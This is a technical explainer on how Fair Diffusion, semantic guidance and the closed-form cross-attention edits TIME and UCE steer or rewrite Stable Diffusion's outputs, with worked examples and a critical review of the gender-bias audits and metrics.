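# Fair Diffusion and concept editing in text-to-image models: what the edits change and what they leave alone

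## How does a text-to-image model turn words into a picture, and where can it be steered?

Text-to-image models are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description. Developers train them on huge collections of captioned images from the web, and the models reproduce much of what those collections contain, including occupational stereotypes, the styles of living artists, nudity and violence. Retraining a model on cleaner data is expensive and does not reliably help. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that filtering out one kind of unwanted content can expose another or introduce new biases.

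Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct existing models. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, proposed Fair Diffusion, which adjusts each picture while the model is making it, so that a request for firefighters returns women as well as men. This is generation-time steering, and it leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Other methods, known as concept editing or concept erasure, use weight edits, which make lasting changes to part of the network so that, for example, an artist's name no longer produces that artist's style.

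Most of the experiments use versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. Researchers developed the main methods on these versions, though newer generators differ from them in important parts.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Given a prompt such as "a photo of a firefighter", it starts with random noise and removes the noise over many steps to make an image.

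First, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, its text embedding. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder comes from CLIP, a separate model that OpenAI had already trained to match images with captions, and stayed fixed while the rest of Stable Diffusion was trained.

The encoder mixes information between tokens, so an embedding represents more than one word. In "a pack of blue roses", the embedding for "roses" carries some information about "blue". The filler tokens that pad a short prompt to a fixed length also carry information about the prompt. *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance* (2023) reports that pictures kept much the same subject and layout when the embeddings of the prompt's actual words were withheld. Changing what "firefighter" means to the model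 therefore involves several embeddings.

Next the program draws a block of random numbers. In the design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), this block is a latent, a compressed stand-in for a picture, which saves a great deal of computation. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent measures 64 by 64 with four numbers at each position, so it holds 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. A seed fixes the random draw, so researchers can run the same prompt and seed before and after an edit and compare the two pictures.

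Then the denoising starts. The U-Net, the main network, takes in the noisy latent, the step number and the text embeddings, and returns a noise estimate, its prediction of the noise in that latent. It learned to do this from real images to which the developers had added known noise. Training adjusted the weights θ to make the average squared error small:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

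Here ε is the noise that the developers added, z_t is the noisy latent at step t, and c is the text embeddings. To generate a picture, the program repeatedly estimates the noise and subtracts a portion of it, commonly around 50 times. Real samplers also rescale the numbers at each step. A decoder then expands the clean latent into the finished picture. The early steps settle the composition and the later ones fill in detail, so the effect of an intervention depends on when it happens as well as where.

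### How the words reach the picture

Text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, of which version 1.4 has 16. In these layers, each position in the half-formed picture looks up information from the text embeddings. Two learned matrices act on the text alone. From a token's embedding c they compute a key and a value:

$$k = W_k c, \qquad v = W_v c$$

A third matrix turns the image features at each position into a query q. The layer multiplies every query with every key, and a softmax function converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one at each position:

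$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = MV$$

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and d is the length of a key. Entry M_ij of the attention map M is the weight of token j at image position i, and the output O is the weighted average of the values. If the only two tokens were "firefighter" and "photo", with scores of 2 and 0 at some position, their weights there would be 0.88 and 0.12, and the output would be mostly the value for "firefighter". Roughly, keys determine where in the picture a word has influence, and values determine what it contributes.

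Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, showed this in Imagen, a Google model. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the attention weights for the bear's pixels were concentrated on the word "bear". They then generated a picture of a lemon cake, changed the prompt to another kind of cake, and reused the attention maps from the first run. This changed the cake but kept the layout. When they used the same seed with fresh maps, the new picture's structure hardly resembled that of the original.

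The matrices W_k and W_v receive only text, not the image or the step number, so a change to how they treat one embedding applies at every step of every picture. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) chose to edit them for this reason in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and report that they make up just 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. Closed-form edits, which compute new weights directly from a formula, mostly target these matrices.

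### Turning up the prompt

The plain noise estimate tends to follow a prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During part of the training the developers drop the caption at random (10% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4), so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation the program obtains both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

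$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr)$$

Here c_p stands for the embeddings of the prompt and s_g for the guidance scale, which is commonly set to 7.5. If the estimate for one of the 16,384 numbers is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the guided value at that scale is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far above the estimate with the prompt. Guidance changes nothing where the prompt makes no difference. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt, and a scale of 0 gives the estimate without it. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule with a weight w equal to s_g − 1, so different papers can report the same guidance strength as numbers that differ by 1.

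Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improved individual samples but made them more alike, and *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) describes guided samples as crowding into the centre of the data distribution. One can infer from these results that guidance may also make pictures of people less varied. If most firefighters in the training images look alike, pulling samples towards the typical case should make the exceptions even rarer.

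### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt "A photo of a firefighter" does not specify the firefighter's gender, age or skin colour, or the light or background. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argue in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that any description of reasonable length leaves such gaps, and that a model that fills them risks perpetuating stereotypes. Unlike a sentence, a picture can't omit these details. Any visible face must have a particular appearance, which depends on the random latent and the associations the model learned for the words in the prompt.

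Those associations can be lopsided. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations from prompts that did not mention gender. An automatic face classifier then sorted the pictures by gender. Depending on the model, it classified 94 to 100% of the firefighters as male. Across all occupations and models, the male share was 76.4%. It did not fall steadily with newer models, and was 77.0% in version 1.5, 81.0% in the later SDXL and 70.1% in SD 3 Medium. The classifier is a weak point because one author checked it on only 50 pictures, agreeing with it on 48, but its errors would have to be large and one-sided to produce a skew of this size.

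Women make up 8% of firefighters in the US statistics that Gupta and Brown used, so the pictures of firefighters are not very far from the workforce, and a set that was half women would be further from it. The gap is much wider for scientists, who are 48% women in the statistics and 1 to 18% women in the pictures. People have to choose what the right share is, since nothing in how the model works determines it.

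The skew is a default, not a limit on what the model can draw. Orgad and colleagues found women in only 4% of the images for "A photo of a CEO", but they also note that a model can usually produce a less expected version, such as a blue rose or a woman in charge of a company, when the prompt asks for it. Fairness steering relies on the model being able to draw things it rarely draws unasked.

### Where to intervene

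The route from prompt to picture offers six places to act.

| Place | What someone can change there | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The words, for instance by adding "female" | Generation-time steering |
| Text embedding | The vectors themselves, or the encoder that computes them | Steering, or a weight edit if the encoder changes |
| Cross-attention | The attention maps, or the matrices W_k and W_v | Steering for maps, a weight edit for matrices |
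| Other internal activations | Intermediate numbers elsewhere in the U-Net | Generation-time steering |
| Noise estimate | The U-Net's output, before the program subtracts it | Generation-time steering |
| Remaining weights | Any other parameters, usually by further training | Weight edit |

Changing the prompt needs no technical access, but it can alter more of the image than intended. Hertz and colleagues observed that adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape as well. *ReFACT* (2023) edits a later stage, the text encoder, so that the name of an office, for example, produces an image of a different person. Kwon and colleagues manipulated images from the U-Net's bottleneck, the narrow middle of the network, and argued that the noise estimate was unsuitable for changing an image's meaning.

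Manuel Brack and colleagues disputed that in *SEGA* (2023), the paper that introduced semantic guidance. They reported that a concept such as "glasses" shows up in a small part of the noise estimate, and that altering 1 to 5% of its numbers is enough to apply the desired change. Fair Diffusion builds on their method. It adds one more term to the guidance formula:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr) + \gamma(z_t, c_e)$$

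The term γ comes from extra noise estimates for short texts such as "female person", whose embeddings are c_e.

Fair Diffusion makes its correction when the program adds up the estimates. It leaves the embeddings of the user's prompt, the attention computation and all the weights unchanged, so removing γ restores the original model exactly. Writers often mistakenly group it with methods that edit embeddings or attention, probably because its extra texts pass through the encoder and the cross-attention layers. Friedrich and colleagues describe Fair Diffusion as a strategy that could run on other editing techniques, but their own evaluation uses semantic guidance.

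### How researchers measure the result

An edit should change its target and leave everything else alone. Papers in this field mostly rely on four automatic measures to show this, and each measure has gaps that affect how the results should be interpreted.

The **CLIP score** measures how well a picture matches its prompt, as the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, multiply that similarity by 2.5, while many image-generation papers multiply it by 100, which gives values around 31 for Stable Diffusion. The score hardly depends on who does what. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) found almost the same value for "A man is walking into the room" and "A room is walking into the man". High scores can also disagree with human judgment. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023),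 Stable Diffusion's pictures scored higher than real photographs with their own captions, although human raters judged the real photographs the best match. The score's accuracy can also vary with gender, which matters for fairness work. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) reports that it differed significantly between images of men and of women for more than half of the concepts tested.

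**FID**, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. It passes both sets through an image-recognition network, summarises each by the mean and covariance of the resulting features, and computes the distance between the two summaries. A lower score is better. FID does not take the prompts into account. *FLD+* (2024) shows that two clearly different distributions can have a distance of zero if their means and covariances match. Because FID summarises the whole set, it can also miss damage limited to certain kinds of picture. After the edits by Orgad and colleagues, FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, but the share of correct pictures for closely related prompts that the edits were not supposed to affect fell from 90% to 68%.

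**LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) estimates how different two pictures look, again using a network's internal features. Researchers use it to compare pictures generated from the same prompt and seed before and after an edit. A high value means the picture changed, but not necessarily for the worse. When Gandikota and colleagues erased artists from Stable Diffusion, LPIPS for other content rose from 0.05 after one erasure to 0.22 after 50. The pictures still fitted their prompts about as well, with a CLIP score of 31.22 after 50 erasures, compared with 31.32 for the unedited model.

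**Classifier accuracy** is the most direct test for erased objects. Testers run an image classifier on the edited model's pictures of the erased class, where accuracy should fall sharply, and of other classes, where it should hold steady. The results depend on which prompts and classes the testers pick. If the other classes have little in common with the erased one, the test will not detect harm to closely related concepts. Low accuracy on the erased class is evidence of suppression (the concept no longer appears under the tested prompts), but showing removal (the model can no longer produce it at all) would take different evidence. Studies of apparent gender also rely on face classifiers, which usually offer only two categories.

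Newer measures fix some of this. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) uses a VQA score and CMMD. The VQA score comes from asking a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about whether the image matches the prompt, and it works better for prompts that combine several things. CMMD is a successor to FID built on CLIP features. The paper warns that CMMD penalises its method for the diversity the method is meant to add. The same problem applies to fairness steering, since a deliberately balanced set of firefighters will tend to lie further from a reference set in which nearly all are men.

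## How does Fair Diffusion change who appears in the pictures?

Fair Diffusion combines semantic guidance with a random draw. The guidance pushes a picture towards or away from whatever a short text describes, such as "female person". The draw decides which way to push each picture, so that a large batch ends up with roughly the mix that someone chose. The draw takes only a line of code. Most of the method's strengths and weaknesses come from the guidance, which is harder to implement.

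### How semantic guidance pushes a picture

To the two noise estimates of ordinary guidance, semantic guidance adds a third, for the short text, and subtracts the estimate without a prompt from it:

$$\psi = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

The result ψ has one entry for each of the latent's 16,384 numbers. An entry far from zero means that the text "female person" changes that number a lot. The program uses ψ as it is to steer towards the concept, and reverses the sign of every entry to steer away from it.

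Most entries are small, and the program discards them. It keeps those with the largest absolute values and multiplies them by a constant:

$$u_j = \begin{cases} s_e\,\psi_j & \text{if } |\psi_j| \ge \eta_\lambda(|\psi|) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here u_j is the push on the j-th number, and the edit scale s_e sets how hard to push. The threshold η_λ is a percentile of the absolute values, so λ = 0.95 keeps the top 5%.

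Suppose a latent had only ten numbers and λ were 0.8, which keeps two of them. With an edit scale of 4, the calculation would go like this:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference ψ | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| After the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
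| After scaling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |

Only the fourth and ninth numbers change. If ordinary guidance had put the fourth at 0.95, steering toward "female person" would raise it to 2.15, while steering away would lower it to −0.25.

In a real latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, most edits need 1 to 5% of the numbers, or about 164 to 819. Changing the style of a whole picture takes more, around 10% according to *SEGA*. The numbers that pass the threshold also tend to fall in the part of the picture being edited, so the threshold works like a mask that nobody had to draw. When the researchers added glasses to a portrait, for example, these numbers closely matched the area where the glasses appeared.

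*The Stable Artist* (Brack, Schramowski and colleagues, 2022) described an earlier version of the method that used a fixed cut-off instead of a percentile. A percentile keeps the number of altered entries constant, whereas with a fixed cut-off the number depends on the size of the differences, which vary with the seed, the prompt and the step.

One of two further settings that control the timing is a warm-up period, during which the program computes the push but does not apply it. The early steps settle the composition, so a longer warm-up keeps more of the original layout. *SEGA* suggests at least 15 steps for edits that should only change details, and fewer, down to about five, for edits that should change the composition.

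The other setting is momentum. The program keeps a running average ν of its past pushes and adds a fraction of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t = u_t + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

The average starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up. If s_m is 0.3 and β_m is 0.6, a number that receives the same push of 1.20 at every step ends up with a push of about 1.71. Pushes that keep changing direction mostly cancel out in the average.

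To apply several concepts at once, the program repeats this for each text, weights the result for each concept, and adds them together. Every text needs its own noise estimate at every step. Fair Diffusion uses two texts, so the U-Net produces four estimates per step instead of the two that ordinary guidance needs.

Combining edits only works if they don't interfere with each other, and the evidence that they don't is fairly good. In one test, *SEGA* added glasses, a smile, curls and a beard to 55 portraits, and human judges found all four in 91% of them. A different set of four edits, which included changing the gender, fully succeeded in 76% of 45 portraits. Gender was one of the easiest attributes to change by itself. The edit was tried on 241 portraits and worked in every one on which the judges agreed. However, these were pictures of "a random person", so the edit didn't have to overcome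 a gender bias associated with an occupation.

The paper also relates the formula to the mathematics of classifier guidance. It notes that this doesn't guarantee performance, because the noise estimates come from an unconstrained network, so the case for semantic guidance depends on experiments.

### From one picture to a chosen mix

Fair Diffusion uses a lookup table to supply instructions for semantic guidance. When a prompt contains a listed concept such as "firefighter", the table gives a pair of opposed instructions, "female person" and "male person". The program picks one of them at random, with equal probability, and steers the picture towards it and away from the other. The choice doesn't depend on what the picture would have shown without this steering, so the program will sometimes push a picture of a woman further towards "female person".

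The code that Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) published with *Fair Diffusion* includes an example for the prompt "a photo of the face of a firefighter". It uses an edit scale of 4, a threshold of 0.95 and a warm-up of ten steps for each of the two texts, with the momentum values given above. At this threshold, each text can change about 819 numbers per step before momentum is applied.

What counts as a fair mix is a separate question. The journal version of the paper, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* by Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), adopts statistical parity:

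$$P(x, y=1 \mid a=1) = P(x, y=1 \mid a=0)$$

Here x is a picture, y = 1 means that it has a given label such as "firefighter", and a is a protected attribute such as apparent gender. Read literally, the equation requires that a woman in the collection be as likely as a man to appear as a firefighter. In their experiments, the researchers apply a simpler rule that each value of the attribute should make up an equal share of the pictures for every occupation, which means half each for two genders. The two conditions are equivalent only if the collection as a whole is balanced, as it roughly was in this study because the male and female occupations offset each other.

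Nothing in the method depends on parity. To get a 70/30 split, the user sets the probability of the draw to 0.7. To match the 8% of women among US firefighters, the user would set it to 0.08. More generally, if p is the probability of steering towards "female person", the expected share of women is

$$S = p\,q_f + (1-p)\,q_m$$

where q_f is the chance that a picture steered towards "female person" shows a woman, and q_m is the chance that one steered towards "male person" still does. The paper does not give this formula, but it follows from the procedure. If steering always works, q_f is 1, q_m is 0, and the share equals p. If steering sometimes fails, the share will be off, although a user who had measured the failures could adjust p to compensate.

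The chosen mix is reliable only in large batches. With an even split, someone who asks for four pictures will get four people of the same gender one time in eight, even if the steering always works. Alternating strictly between the two directions would avoid this.

The program can correct a skew only after somebody has noticed it and listed it in the table. Friedrich and colleagues note that parity also requires attributes that people can define, measure and separate from one another. A deployed table would need to leave prompts such as "a male nurse" alone, since a random draw would override the user's choice half the time. The researchers also warn that a malicious user could use the same controls to strengthen a stereotype.

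### What the audit found

Before steering anything, the researchers looked for gender bias in three places: the training images, CLIP and the generated pictures.

The training images came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. It has no labels for occupation or gender, so the researchers used CLIP to find images that resembled the text "A photo of the face of a firefighter", and did the same for about 150 occupations, which gave them 1.83 million images. FairFace, an automatic face classifier, then sorted the faces into male and female. Women were in the majority for 64 occupations and men for 86, and only about 5% of the occupations were close to balanced. Science and engineering leaned male, while the arts and caregiving leaned female.

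"Fair Diffusion" tested CLIP for gender bias by measuring how much closer the embedding of a person's image lies to pictures of, for example, science than to pictures of the arts. The test compares the average for men with the average for women and divides the gap by the standard deviation. The result was 0.63 for science against the arts, 0.57 for engineering against caregiving and 0.58 for career against family. All three gaps were statistically significant, and in each one images of men leaned more towards the stereotypically male concept than images of women did.

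It's less clear what this means for Stable Diffusion, because the test examines how CLIP encodes images and Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. The two encoders were trained together and probably share many associations, so the result is suggestive, but it does not measure what reaches the U-Net. The researchers also report much larger gaps, up to 1.57, between White men and Black women, but those comparisons used three images per group. Six images can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so no test of this kind could give strong evidence from so few images.

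Finally, they generated 250 pictures for each of 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same wording as in the search, and compared the share of women with the share in LAION. The two shares were within four percentage points for 22% of the occupations, which the researchers call reflection. The pictures were further from balance than the data for 56% of the occupations and closer to balance for the remaining 22%.

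Whether the model appears to make stereotypes worse, as the 56% figure suggests, depends heavily on which training images one compares its pictures with. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested this on 62 occupations in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, using almost the same prompt in one of their tests. They measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training images were. When they selected training images whose captions named the occupation, Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures were 10.87 percentage points further from balance. When they used only images whose captions resembled the prompt and did not mention gender, the gap fell to 1.55 points.

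People writing captions mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Among the training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. A prompt that just says "mechanic" resembles the captions without gender, and the images with those captions show a higher share of men than the mechanic images overall. The model may simply be reproducing that part of its data.

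Friedrich and colleagues selected images by their resemblance to the prompt instead of by keyword, which probably avoids some of this problem. But many of the selected images could still have captions that named the gender, so their finding is weak evidence that the model adds a bias of its own. Their discussion of firefighters does not strengthen that evidence. They describe a higher share of women in the pictures than in the data as a stronger bias, but for a mostly male job it would be a weaker one.

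The wording of the prompt also affects who appears in the pictures. *Debias Anything* (2026) cites measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which the share of women among doctors ranged from 4 to 58% across four prompt templates, while nurses were all women under every template. An audit that uses only one template per occupation can't detect variation like that found for doctors.

None of this casts doubt on the skew in the pictures themselves, and that skew is what Fair Diffusion tries to correct.

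### Did steering produce the intended mix?

For the main test, the researchers regenerated the 37,500 pictures from the same seeds, this time with steering. They treated an occupation as fair if women appeared in 50% of its pictures, plus or minus 4 percentage points. They looked at occupations that leaned female in LAION separately from those that leaned male, because opposite skews cancel out in an overall average.

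Steering moved the medians of both groups from well outside the band to inside it. All six occupations that the researchers show individually also moved inside the band, whichever way the model had leaned before.

This is a good result, but the median can be inside the band even if most occupations fall above or below it. The researchers acknowledge that the shares still varied for some occupations. They also suggest that gender is not binary and that nobody can reliably read it from a face.

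Chance would also produce some of this spread, according to a simple calculation that is not in the paper. If the steering never failed, each picture would be a fair coin flip. Over 250 pictures, the number of women would average 125, with a standard deviation of about 7.9. It would fall outside the band of 115 to 135 about 18% of the time, or for about 28 of the 150 occupations. The chance that six occupations picked in advance would all fall inside the band is only about 30%. With 1,000 pictures per occupation, the share of occupations outside the band would drop to about 1%.

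The medians are therefore sensible to report, and they rule out frequent failure. If the model would otherwise always draw an occupation as male, and steering towards "male person" always works, then women appear only in the half of the pictures steered towards "female person". The share of women can only reach 46% if the steering succeeds in at least 92% of that half.

All of these numbers depend on FairFace, a classifier with only two gender categories. Friedrich and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that it is free of bias. Classifiers can also be much less accurate on generated faces than on real ones. *SEGA*, a paper by some of the same researchers, tried to label its portraits with a classifier that was over 95% accurate on real celebrity photos. Its accuracy on generated faces fell below 20% for some attributes, so the researchers switched to human judges. FairFace may do much better,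 particularly on gender, but checking a sample against human labels would have made the results more convincing.

The journal version adds two experiments to the 2023 preprint, *Fair Diffusion* by Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues. One tests three age groups: under 20, 20 to 39, and 40 or over. Without steering, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew mostly people between 20 and 39. For each picture, the program picked one group at random, steered towards it and steered away from the other two. This brought each group's share to within 4 percentage points of 33%. The experiment shows that the method can handle more than two options, though it needs a third instruction to do so.

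In the other new experiment, the researchers applied the gender correction to Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF and Paella. Unlike Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd IF works directly on pixels and Paella works on a grid of discrete tokens. The correction reduced the gender skew in all three models.

### When the instructions don't work

The wording of the instructions mattered. The researchers tried four alternatives to their pair of instructions, again on all 150 occupations. The table shows the versions used to steer pictures towards women.

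| Steer towards | Steer away from | Both group medians in the band? |
|---|---|---|
| "female person" | "male person" | Yes |
| "female person" | nothing | No |
| "female person" | "male person, female person" | No |
| "female gender" | "gender" | No |
| "female person" | "female person, male person, non-binary person" | No |

All four alternatives still gave a better balance than no steering. Steering towards "female person" alone did quite well, so most of the effect seems to come from the positive instruction. In the third and fifth rows, the same words appear in both the positive and negative instructions, which interfere with each other. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the fourth wording failed because Stable Diffusion has learned little about the word "gender". They also note that some wordings produced faces that were harder to classify, so measurement error may explain part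 of the shortfall.

The Fair Diffusion paper also describes instructions that use the term "non-binary" as fragile. The problem is more basic than wording, because semantic guidance can only use directions that the model already has, and there may be no usable direction for a group that the model represents poorly. The lookup table accepts, in principle, any identity that someone can describe, but the study shows reliable results only for men, women and three age groups. The last row of the results table does not test whether the method can produce non-binary people, and a classifier with two categories could not have checked that.

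Some occupations were also a problem, and the clearest failure was "dishwasher". When asked for the face of a dishwasher, the model mostly drew the fronts of kitchen appliances, and steering a picture of an appliance towards "female person" has little effect. A search of LAION for the same phrase also returned mainly machines. Matching words against a table can't determine which meaning the model will draw.

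Stronger settings might fix some of these cases, but the researchers kept the settings fairly low because stronger steering changes more of the picture.

### Does the rest of the picture stay the same?

Friedrich and colleagues say that the composition stays the same, with only minor changes outside the person's appearance. This is one of the method's main advantages, and there is good reason to expect it, because the push starts only after the warm-up and alters a small part of the noise estimate.

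However, the direct evidence is only a few example pictures, in which the same seed gives a male and then a female firefighter with a similar pose and background. The paper also compares steering with two changes to the prompt. Asking for "a female firefighter" altered helmets, clothes and backgrounds, and sometimes did not change the apparent gender. Adding a clause saying that anyone can be a firefighter gave completely different pictures. This comparison also relies on a few examples from one occupation, and the researchers did not measure image similarity, with LPIPS for example, across the 37,500 pairs they already had.

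The best numbers come from general tests of semantic guidance. In *SEGA*, people compared semantic guidance edits with those of Composable Diffusion, another method that combines noise estimates, in cases where both had made the requested change. They judged the semantic guidance picture closer to the original in 83% of cases and the Composable Diffusion picture closer in 13%. The edits covered several kinds of change and were not specifically about gender in occupations, so these results are only indirect evidence about Fair Diffusion.

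Keeping the composition can also be a drawback, because the composition may itself carry a stereotype. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared images of men and women in the same occupations, generated from the same seeds, and found that the men tended to be doing the job while the women posed for the camera. The paper then tested Fair Diffusion with instructions about these differences in place of the usual gender pair. In the examples shown, the woman was still posing or idle every time. Fair Diffusion starts editing only after the layout has settled, which makes the layout hard to change.

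## How can a model's associations be rewritten in its cross-attention weights?

Fair Diffusion repeats its correction for every picture and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The alternative is to edit the cross-attention matrices W_k and W_v once, so that a word such as "firefighter" affects the pictures differently, and then generate pictures as usual.

Two methods compute the new matrices from a formula. Orgad and colleagues introduced Text-to-Image Model Editing (TIME), and Gandikota and colleagues extended it into Unified Concept Editing (UCE).

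### TIME: making one prompt behave like another

TIME takes a source prompt that leaves a detail unspecified, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt that specifies it, such as "a pack of blue roses". The edit is meant to make the source prompt produce what the destination prompt produces now. The method first pairs the tokens that the two prompts share. It drops "blue", which has no match, but the destination prompt's embedding for "roses" already carries some of that word's meaning.

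Let c_i be the embedding of the i-th token in the source prompt, c_i* the embedding of its partner in the destination prompt, and W₀ the original value matrix. The target for the source token is the value that its partner has now, v_i* = W₀c_i*. TIME looks for the new matrix W that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures how far the source tokens' new values are from their targets. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that adds up the squared changes to every entry of the matrix. A larger λ keeps the matrix closer to the original but makes the edit less thorough.

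This is a regularised least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero and collecting the terms that contain W gives

$$W\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Bigr) = \lambda W_0 + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the new weights:

$$W = \Bigl(\lambda W_0 + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

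The term λI guarantees that the inverse exists. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so a handful of tokens can't determine the whole matrix. Many matrices would meet the targets equally well, and the penalty selects one near the original. The same method edits the key matrix. Each of the 16 cross-attention layers has an independent solution, and computing all of them took Orgad and colleagues about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

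They tested 104 edits of this kind, such as making dogs green, and used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the new attribute. The share showing it rose from 10.5% to 88% for the source prompts, and from 12% to 69% for related prompts that should follow the edit, such as "a puppy". Accuracy on neighbouring prompts fell from 90% to 68%. The choice of λ involves a trade-off between success on related prompts and accuracy on neighbouring ones. On eight validation edits, raising λ from 0.1 to 100,000 cut the former from 68% to 33% and raised the latter from 65% to 75%.

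Like semantic guidance, TIME can only redirect a prompt to something the model already generates. Edits were more likely to succeed when the unedited model handled the destination prompt well (the correlation was 0.73).

### UCE: naming what should stay the same

The general penalty discourages all changes to the matrix equally, whether they affect closely related concepts or embeddings that no prompt ever produces. An edit that makes more doctors women may therefore also change teachers. UCE's answer is a list P of concepts to preserve. With E as the set of concepts to edit, it minimises

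$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same as in TIME. The second compares the new output for each preserved concept with the old output, and is zero if the edit leaves all of them alone. To write the solution compactly, let the columns of the matrix C_E be the embeddings to edit, the columns of V* their targets, and the columns of C_P the embeddings to preserve. The same derivation as before leads to

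$$W = \bigl(V^* C_E^\top + W_0\,C_P C_P^\top\bigr)\bigl(C_E C_E^\top + C_P C_P^\top\bigr)^{-1}$$

For a concept of several tokens, such as an artist's full name, UCE aligns the last token of the concept with the last token of the target. The edit takes less than a minute and needs no training images.

In practice the general penalty has not gone away. Without it, the second bracket has an inverse only if the listed embeddings between them cover all 768 dimensions, which a short list can't do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add 768 artificial items to the list, one for each coordinate direction, and preserving these amounts to adding TIME's penalty. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, write the full objective with separate weights for the two kinds of preservation:

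$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - W_0 \rVert_F^2$$

If the list is empty, this is the same as TIME. The version in *SPEED* (2025) also weights the first term, so a user can favour either thorough editing or preservation.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that the old matrix was the identity, so every embedding came out unchanged. The edit should send (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) should stay where it is. For UCE without the extra penalty, the two brackets are

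$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 1.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives UCE's new matrix. TIME has no list, so it works only from the edited embedding and the penalty, here with λ = 1:

$$W_{\text{UCE}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{TIME}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

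The table shows where each matrix sends four embeddings.

| Embedding | Role | After TIME | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Edited, target (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Should stay put | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Unlisted neighbour | (0.4, 1.0) | (0.45, 0.95) |
| (0, 1) | Unlisted, no overlap with the edited one | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

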